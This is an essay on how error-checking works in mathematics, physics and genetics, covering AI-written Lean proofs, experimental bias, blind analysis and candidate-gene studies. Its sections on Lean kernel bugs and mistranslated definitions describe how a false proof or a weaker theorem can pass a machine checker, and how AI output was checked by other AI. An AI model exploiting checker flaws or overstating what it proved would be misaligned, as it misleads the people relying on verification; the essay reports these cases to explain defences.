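Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. He published the 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic tells this history in its announcement of the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

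A team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote that proof in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, it contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no other mathematics. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a shared platform that recorded which statements depended on which.

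Agents also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Missing the error would have wasted effort but could not have made the final theorem false, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of the lemma.

Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, on the assumption that the theorems used in its proof were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have appeared proved. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had used a placeholder or any axiom beyond the three allowed. A tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a statement in a separate reference file and ran the whole proof through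 the kernel again. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently by other programmers, also accepted the proof.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a five-year, £1 million project to formalize the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled Anthropic's code himself and looked for cheating. He asked an agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about a hundred lines, and he inspected them and found only a harmless convenience. But Buzzard had already thought Wiles's proof 99.9% likely to be correct, so the check could hardly raise his confidence. He was more impressed by how quickly AI could formalize thousands of pages of literature, because the same method could work on papers that nobody has checked.

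Many of the intermediate theorems are narrower than the famous results they are named after, and the project's documentation warns people not to cite them as the general versions. This does not weaken the final theorem, which is stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. A proof that uses an odd intermediate definition still has to reach that statement.

### New theorems with formal proofs

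Formal checking matters more for a new theorem, because experts do not already have a proof they trust. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, which means roughly that some easily described polynomials cannot be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean, which no human mathematician had yet checked.

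OpenAI posted its own proof, also with a Lean version, about four hours later. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps. Within days, researchers were discussing the theorem's uses. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work went far beyond earlier techniques but its range of uses needed more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said the more famous P versus NP problem would still need new methods. Researchers could turn to these questions so quickly because computer scientists had known the statement for decades and two companies had separately formalized a proof of it. A mistake in one company's definitions would probably not appear in the other's, though similar AI models may make similar mistakes.

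OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, Buzzard's Lean project, mentions that three have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean helped. Even if Lean made no difference, three withdrawn papers would all come from the 55% without Lean code about one time in six.

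Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster released three results about fluid equations but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished. Fortnow notes that researchers also use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that people can follow.

### An error in a physics paper

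Formalization can also expose errors in old papers. The two-Higgs-doublet model extends the standard theory of particles by adding a second set of Higgs fields. It makes physical sense only if the potential, the formula for the energy of the Higgs fields, cannot fall without limit. *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model*, published in 2006 by the physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel, gave a theorem about when this condition holds. In 2026 the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith tried to formalize the theorem in Lean and found that it was false.

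The 2006 argument works one direction at a time. A direction fixes the proportions of the fields, and r is their overall strength. The energy in a given direction is ar² + br, where a and b depend on the direction. It has a lowest value if a is positive, or if a is zero and b is not negative. The mistake was to conclude that the whole potential has a lowest value if every direction has one.

A simplified example shows why this does not follow. A number s between 0 and 1 stands for the direction, with a = s⁴ and b = −s. When s is 0, the energy is always 0. In every other direction, the lowest energy is −1/(4s²), which is −25 when s is 0.1 and −2,500 when s is 0.01. Each direction has a lowest energy, but these energies fall without limit as s approaches 0. Kempe's assumption about his two colour swaps was a similar mistake.

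The theorem still holds if a is positive in every direction, so the error affects only borderline potentials. Still, it remained in a widely cited paper for twenty years. No measurement could have exposed it, because it concerns what follows from an equation, not how particles behave. Tooby-Smith made one of the first attempts to formalize a physics paper, so this one case cannot show how common such errors are.

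### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a computer program, so it can have bugs. A single bug that let someone prove a contradiction in Lean would let them prove any statement, including false ones.

In summer 2026 people found several such bugs with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July (Lean release notes, 2026). A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false proof, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The comparator tool, which runs suspicious code in isolation, was not vulnerable.

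A more serious bug appeared three days later. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no placeholders. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof worked only because the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a repair within an hour.

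This bug could fool comparator too. nanoda did not have it, but according to Lean's notice, Kumar exploited it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. A second kernel therefore gives less protection against an attacker who knows the faults in both than against accidental errors, because an honest proof is much less likely to trigger two unrelated bugs.

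In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits later presented a bogus proof of the theorem that fits on a screen. The proof used a fault outside the kernel, in compiled code for cutting up text. By Lean's definition, one operation gave an empty piece of text, but the compiled code gave the whole text, so Lean could prove that the empty text and the whole text were equal. Listing the axioms would have exposed the trick, because relying on compiled code adds a fourth axiom.

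Lean's manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with comparator and several kernels. Buzzard thought it extremely unlikely that the agents that wrote the Fermat proof had exploited a bug, partly because the code visibly develops the mathematics the theorem needs.

### Whether Lean proved the right theorem

According to the same manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Lean gives every expression a value, even expressions mathematicians would call undefined. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

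Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can hide a mistake. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. An AI system can therefore translate the definition into Lean and write a proof of an identity about the number that passes Lean's check, even though the number defined in the textbook does not exist.

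Mistranslation has already happened on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

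A formal theorem may also be correct but weaker than the result announced. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers less than the company announced. People can catch the difference by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem but much harder for a theorem that depends on hundreds of new definitions.

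### What the check says about the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues mainly argue that a valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The chatbot instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof.

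Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, the paper and the code prove different bounds on a pressure term by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere is relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

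Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. Some texts define a number that exists only if a certain equation has no solutions, and no program can determine for every equation whether it has solutions. This limit applies to a program that must handle every text. A person can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

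*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) treats the written account only as an explanation, and bases trust in the result on Lean's kernel, the list of axioms and careful human reading of the formal definitions and statements. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn from the written argument. One practical answer is to publish a guide linking the written argument to the formal proof. The guide for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) matches each numbered statement and proof step to its Lean code and lists the differences in form.

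### True theorems and important ones

In a September 2026 declaration quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, 25 Fields Medal winners objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Bastounis and colleagues add that mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, largely because they expect the ideas in a proof to be useful elsewhere. They would value a correct Lean proof less if nobody could understand it. According to the reference list of *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

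Even an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have some value, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and would then hold without that assumption. But a kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important, so it would accept the example about p and q as well as Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians and AI companies still choose which theorems to prove, and prestige and publicity can influence that choice even when nobody can dispute the proofs.

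A commenter on Fortnow's post asked whether Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture about three-dimensional spaces, had advanced mathematics or just solved a problem. Another replied that mathematicians had since used Perelman's techniques for controlling Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing a curved space, on other problems. They could learn that the techniques worked there only by trying them.

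## Repeated measurement in physics

Physicists check a measurement by making another one, preferably with different equipment, and seeing whether the two values agree within their stated uncertainties. They have nothing like a proof assistant for this. A physicist who reports 100 ± 4 usually means that the true value should lie between 96 and 104 about two times in three. Physicists have measured some constants for more than a century, so anyone can compare the early values and their uncertainties with later measurements from better instruments.

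A stated uncertainty has to cover both random and systematic errors. Random errors vary from one reading to the next, so averaging more readings reduces their effect. A systematic error, such as one caused by a badly set clock, shifts every reading in the same direction, and more readings with the same clock will not reveal it. Physicists have to think of a possible systematic error before they can allow for it.

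### The speed of light

In 1935 Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published a measurement of the speed of light, 299,774 ± 6 km per second, from an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun in California before his death. Physicists using a different method got 299,771 in 1937 and again in 1940, and 299,776 in 1941. Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, combined the evidence in 1942 and got 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, about four of Birge's standard deviations higher.

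*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) quotes Birge's later explanation. Eight results by six investigators using four methods had agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied, though all were too low. Birge concluded that an investigator whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults until the result comes close to it, and "then he stops!" Birge may have added to the problem. He had divided Pease and Pearson's readings into good and bad, and took the uncertainty of ±6 from only the good ones. Including all the readings would have raised it to about ±13 and put the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

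People who used the speed of light to measure distances helped to correct its value. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals and using the speed of light to convert the times into distances. Birge's value gave distances that were consistently wrong, and 299,787.6 km/s worked better. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found the same kind of mismatch with distances measured on the ground. Only after checking his equipment and calculations did he work backwards to the speed of light, getting 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had separately analysed the mismatch, and her correction implied 299,792.3. In 1950 Erik Bergstrand timed light over several kilometres and got 299,792.7, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.25.

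Physicists therefore kept a wrong value for about 15 years, probably in part because of what they expected to find. But the error was only one part in 18,000.

### How often the stated errors were too small

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements of the speed of light and other constants with later ones. It calculated a "surprise index", the share of new results more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. This share should be about 2% if the old value and its uncertainty were right. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that the actual share was between about 10% and 40%.

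The 2% benchmark is slightly too low, because the new measurement also has an error. About 10% of pairs of sound measurements will differ by that much if the two are equally precise, and about 4% will if the new one is twice as precise. Physicists seldom repeat a measurement unless they expect to improve on it, so 4% is probably closer to the right benchmark, and most of the surprises still need another explanation.

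Physicists may state uncertainties that are too small only because they are overconfident. One of Henrion and Fischhoff's cases is better evidence that they steered towards an expected answer. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes measurements of the ratio between the ohm as physicists define it and the standard ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards, which should be one. The reported values were so close to one that, given their stated uncertainties, the chance of such good agreement was only 1 in 200.

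Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) made a much larger comparison, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from nuclear physics, particle physics, medical trials and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing. Every quantity had at least five measurements. Bailey divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty. For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20 and have a combined uncertainty of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they are 4 standard uncertainties apart.

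| | More than 2 apart | More than 3 apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Seven fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |

By this measure, physicists judge their own uncertainties no better than medical researchers do. Bailey cites a similar comparison between particle physics and psychology, which the statistician Larry Hedges made in 1987. In both fields, almost half of the quantities had statistically significant disagreements. If reliability meant only agreement within stated errors, these results would be strong evidence against the idea that the stronger feedback in physics makes it more reliable.

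Uncertainties in physics are often much smaller, relative to the quantity measured, than those in medicine, and in nuclear and particle physics they halve about every 15 years. A new medical measurement is typically less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can cost almost four times as much. Physicists who disagree can often wait for a measurement precise enough to settle the matter.

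In the comparisons between laboratories, participants did not know the expected value or one another's results. Large disagreements were still most common in these comparisons, so wishful thinking cannot be the main cause. Most large errors probably come from faults that nobody noticed. In 1996 a German team's value for Newton's gravitational constant was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and the team needed eight years to find the mistaken assumption about its apparatus. Several half-lives of radioactive materials measured at the US standards institute disagreed with other laboratories' values because a ring that held the samples had been slipping for 35 years.

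Expectations may hide some disagreements between measurements. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, a pattern that did not appear in the medical data. Shared methods could also produce this pattern. Researchers cannot quantify an error they have not thought of, but Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that looking for possible errors is valuable even when it does not yield a numerical estimate.

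### Feynman's story about Millikan

Richard Feynman told the best-known story about how expectations influence measurements in physics. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops fall, and got a value slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, the next value was a little higher, the one after that a little higher again, and so on until physicists reached the right one. He said they looked for mistakes when their results were far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when the results were close. Helmreich (2025) quotes a biography of Feynman in which later experimenters likewise "slowly closed in on" the correct result.

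The published values of the electron charge do not show a slow climb. The table gives some of them, from scipython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021).

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
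| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |

The modern value is 1.6022. The X-ray results reached it within about three years, and Bearden's 1931 value was slightly too high. Of the X-ray results, only Wadlund's and Bäcklin's seem low enough that Millikan's figure might have influenced them, and Bäcklin's margin of error includes the modern value. Wadlund's result fits Feynman's explanation well, since it almost equals Millikan's and is four standard deviations too low, but a single result doesn't establish a trend.

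The collection has no measurements between 1917 and 1928, and includes only papers that its compiler could get. The published values also leave out any results that researchers discarded. Millikan wrote that his paper included every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows that he left some out, a few of them because their charges were too far from what he expected. Feynman may therefore have been right about how physicists behave, although the gradual drift he described does not appear in these figures.

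Jeng gives a better example. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

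Expectation can also pull results towards a correct value. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) argues that astronomers' measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, may have bunched around a popular figure because of peer pressure. Astronomers could choose among many reasonable inputs and corrections, and most compared their answer with the popular one. Later measurements using pairs of stars that eclipse each other gave nearly the same distance, so the popular figure was about right.

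### How blind analysis works

Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10.0 and a team's first result is 10.6. The apparatus has three faults. Correcting them would change the result by −0.4, −0.2 and +0.5, so the right answer is 10.5. If the team finds and corrects only the first two faults, its result becomes 10.0. Because this matches the accepted value, the team may never look for the third fault.

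In a blind analysis, someone outside the team first shifts the data by a secret amount, say −3.7. The team now starts with 6.9. After two corrections it has 6.3, but it can't tell whether this agrees with the accepted value, so it has no reason to stop there. The team works through all its planned checks, finds the third fault and reaches 6.8. It then fixes its method and agrees to publish whatever comes out. The outsider reveals the shift only after that, and the team adds 3.7 to get 10.5.

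William Fairbank's group at Stanford reported signs of free quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge. Its first measurements included charges of −0.343 and +0.328, both close to a third in size, but other groups found no free quarks. When Fairbank's group later analysed data with a secret offset, it got +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted neither the quark theory nor any other major theory. Choices the group made during a complicated calculation had probably produced the earlier agreement.

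*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Muon g-2 collaboration at Fermilab hid its result from its own analysts in two ways. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set the exact rate of the clock that timed the data and kept it secret. Five groups then analysed the data, each with its own secret offset as well. Near the end, they switched to a shared offset to compare results, which exposed small problems in two of the analyses. Correcting these changed the values by a few parts per billion. The collaboration learned the true clock rate only after it had finalised every part of the calculation.

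Blind analysis stops people from choosing corrections because they like the answer. It cannot find a fault that nobody looks for.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

On 23 September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos travelled about 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 61 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. OPERA had analysed the data blind, using old timing corrections until the end.

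Other evidence already counted against the result. In 1987 astronomers saw a supernova about 168,000 light years away, and detectors picked up its neutrinos a few hours before telescopes recorded its light. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. But OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy, so it remained possible that only high-energy neutrinos travel that fast. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that such neutrinos should lose much of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, found no sign of this loss.

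In November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of particles. This ruled out an error in matching the neutrinos to long bursts, and the neutrinos still appeared to arrive about 62 nanoseconds early. But the team had used the same clock and cables, so the second measurement had the same fault.

The team found the cause that winter and announced it in February 2012. An optical fibre carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver to the underground clock was not fully plugged in. The signal reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so the detector recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in the clock itself, partly cancelled this error. Physicists confirmed the timing shift by studying natural particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The two detectors' clocks had been out of sync from 2008 until the team fixed the cable.

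In March, ICARUS reported that neutrinos travelled at about the speed of light. Four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed in June, nearly nine months after the first announcement. Bailey notes that the original claim was never published in a journal, because OPERA's article gave the corrected result.

OPERA's members would have become famous if the result had held. Some had refused to sign the first paper, and the collaboration's spokesman and its physics coordinator resigned in March 2012 after a vote of no confidence narrowly failed to remove them. Nearly everyone else expected Einstein's theory to be right, which gave them a reason to look for a mistake. This expectation helped physicists reach the truth, but it did not settle the question, because anyone could inspect the cable and rival teams could time the neutrinos themselves.

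### The muon's magnetism

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The simplest theory gives it a g-factor of exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise this slightly. Physicists call half the excess over 2 the muon's anomaly, which is about 0.00116592. Unknown particles could also change the anomaly, so a gap between its measured value and the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, might be the first sign of a new particle.

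An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York reported such a gap in 2001. Later that year Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler showed that part of the prediction had the wrong sign, even though two groups of theorists had agreed on it. Correcting the sign made the gap smaller, but later data and calculations widened it to about 3.5 standard deviations. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) write in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that this discrepancy motivated both the new experiment at Fermilab and an international effort to improve the prediction.

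The table gives the anomaly in units of 10⁻¹¹. The measured values combine the Brookhaven and Fermilab results.

| Year | Measured | Predicted | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6 |

The discrepancy disappeared because the prediction rose by 223 units, while the measurement hardly changed. The final measurement is nearly six standard deviations from the old prediction, more than the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

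The prediction changed because of one difficult term, which describes how particles made of quarks affect the muon. Theorists had estimated it from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles. In 2020 a group of theorists called BMW calculated it directly, using supercomputers to simulate the force between quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The resulting prediction was much closer to the measured anomaly. In 2023 a collision experiment in Novosibirsk also got a higher value for the term than earlier experiments had, including its own predecessor. Other groups' simulations largely supported BMW's result, and in May 2025 the international theory group adopted the simulated value for its official prediction. Fermilab announced its final measurement a week later.

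The Brookhaven value was already public when BMW did its work, so the theorists could have done what Birge described and improved their calculation until it matched the experiment. But several groups ran their simulations separately, and some hid their results from themselves until they had finished. Many physicists also had reasons to hope that the discrepancy was real. Theorists had published hundreds of papers on new particles that might explain it, and Isaac wrote in 2022 that it was "pointing the way to new physics". The revised prediction disappointed these physicists, but they could not keep the old one without explaining why the simulations were wrong.

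The correction took 24 years from Brookhaven's first announcement, and it is still incomplete. When the theorists adopted the new prediction, nobody knew why the collision experiments disagreed with each other. The new prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so a small effect from unknown particles could still go undetected. Fermilab's precautions worked very well for the measurement, but comparing it with the prediction also depended on an auxiliary hypothesis about quarks, which Fermilab's physicists could not test with their own equipment.

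### Theories that experiment does not reach

String theorists work without this kind of correction. In string theory, particles are vibrations of tiny strings, and gravity follows from the same theory as the other forces. The strings are probably so small that seeing them directly would take about 10¹⁵ times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The theory also seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes with different particles, so theorists have been unable to derive a point prediction whose failure would refute it.

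Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can still have good reasons to trust string theory. They have looked hard for another theory that unifies all the forces and have not found one. String theory has also explained things it was not designed to explain. Physicists developed it around 1970 to describe the force inside atomic nuclei, then found that it included a particle with the properties expected of a carrier of gravity. Dawid adds that similar reasoning has worked before. Physicists had few alternatives to the Higgs boson and trusted the idea for decades before they found it at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012. He thinks such arguments can justify some confidence before experiments are possible, but cannot replace experiments.

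A small calculation, similar to one that Dawid published with Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger in 2015, shows when the failure to find alternatives to string theory matters. Suppose the number of possible theories of the required kind is equally likely to be small or large. If there are few, string theory has a 50% chance of being right, and if there are many, 5%, so its overall chance is 27.5%. Suppose also that physicists would fail to find an alternative 80% of the time if there were few, but only 40% of the time if there were many. Their failure then raises the chance that string theory is right to 35%. But if hardly anyone is looking, they might fail 75% of the time even if there were many, and their failure would raise the chance only to about 28%.

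The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks physicists are in this second position. In *Lost in Math* (2018), she argues that theorists without data have relied on their sense of beauty, and that hiring and funding reward work on ideas that are already popular. Physicists have other approaches to quantum gravity, such as loop quantum gravity, though string theorists generally consider them less complete. Her account relies largely on interviews and her own experience, so it cannot show how much hiring and funding have affected what theorists believe.

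George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to Dawid's proposal on principle in a 2014 article in *Nature*. They held that a theory is scientific only if some observation would persuade its supporters to abandon it. They also feared that relaxing this standard would make it harder to defend science against people who reject its results. The standard would be too strict if it ruled out theories just because today's instruments are too weak to test them, since astronomers once had no way to test many correct ideas. It is more reasonable if it only requires theorists not to call a theory well supported before anyone can test it.

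Untested ideas in physics have a mixed record. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) observes that physicists' enthusiasm for the theory of quarks and for cosmology based on Einstein's theory led in productive directions. But in the 1990s most cosmologists believed that the universe contained just enough matter for it to expand at escape speed, and later measurements found only about a third of that amount. Many theorists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry, an elegant theory closely linked to string theory. It has not found them, and in 2016 some theorists conceded an old bet that it would and handed over bottles of cognac. Supersymmetry could still be true at higher energies, but moving the prediction there is the kind of retreat that Ellis and Silk complained about.

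String theory has remained the most popular approach to quantum gravity for about four decades without a decisive test. The weak-feedback thesis would predict this, but so would the view that string theory is the best idea available. Nobody knows whether string theory is wrong, so we cannot count it as an error that lasted too long.

String theorists do get strong feedback on their mathematics. In 1991 Philip Candelas and colleagues used string theory to predict that a certain six-dimensional shape contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular type. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated a different number by computer. They found a mistake in their program, and the corrected answer matched the physicists' prediction. The match showed that the physicists' methods could solve a hard problem in geometry, but the numbers would have matched whether or not strings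 exist.

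## Genetics before and after large samples

String theorists may wait a very long time for a decisive experiment, but geneticists who study behaviour waited about fifteen years. In the 1990s they began looking for the differences in DNA that make some people more likely than others to become depressed or to score well on intelligence tests, usually in only a few hundred people. Then reading DNA became cheap enough for them to study hundreds of thousands. Depression was still just as complicated, so if findings about its genetics became more reliable, the difficulty of the subject can't be the whole reason the earlier ones were unreliable.

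### Testing one gene at a time

In a candidate gene study, researchers choose one gene on biological grounds and test whether people with different versions of it differ in some trait. Many antidepressants block a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, which made the gene for this protein, the serotonin transporter gene, a natural candidate for studies of depression. A stretch of DNA that helps control the gene comes in a short and a long version, which laboratories could tell apart fairly easily with the methods of the time.

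The guess was reasonable, but most studies were much too small to test it. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) cites a review of 103 psychiatric studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for a combined effect of a candidate gene and the environment. The median study had 345 people. In a 2018 study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest association raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Researchers would need about 34,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 345 people, they would get a significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the variant did nothing, so a significant result would be almost no evidence of a real effect. Even if the effect were real, about a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

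Like the economist studying the minimum wage, researchers also had many analyses to choose from. They could define depression by a diagnosis, a symptom score or the number of episodes, measure stress in several ways, and analyse only men, only women or everyone.

Journals then published mainly the successes. In the same review, 96% of first reports of an effect were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. If the effects had been real, the larger replications should have succeeded more often.

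### The serotonin transporter gene and depression

Early studies of the serotonin transporter gene disagreed about whether it affected depression. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation. They had followed 847 New Zealanders to age 26, and reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the gene. If the gene matters only under stress, studies that ignored stress would get inconsistent results. By July 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations.

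The hypothesis was sensible, but it also explained away the gene's earlier failures by adding a condition. When later studies failed to find the combined effect, defenders added more conditions, suggesting that the gene mattered only for repeated depression or only for certain kinds of stress. This is the difficulty Duhem described. Any of these excuses could have been true, and a study of a few hundred people could not rule them out.

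The literature kept growing. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search for articles on genetic associations with the illness returned more than 1,500 results, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Reviewers pooled studies to try to settle the serotonin transporter question, but they disagreed too. According to *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*, one review of 5 studies and another of 14 found no combined effect of the gene and stress, while a 2014 review of 81 studies found one with a p-value of 0.0000009. Such a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pooled result, but it doesn't rule out the publication bias that misled readers in Nissen and colleagues' model.

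Two analyses from 2018 suggest that publication bias had inflated the effect. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a survey of such analyses, gives their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that stress raises the odds of depression equally whichever version of the gene people have. One team pooled published studies of 51,449 people and got 1.18 (95% range 1.09 to 1.28). Another team collected original data on 21,135 people from many research groups, analysed them by a plan fixed in advance, and got 1.05 (0.91 to 1.21). The second range includes both 1 and 1.18, so that analysis alone could not rule out either no effect or the first team's estimate.

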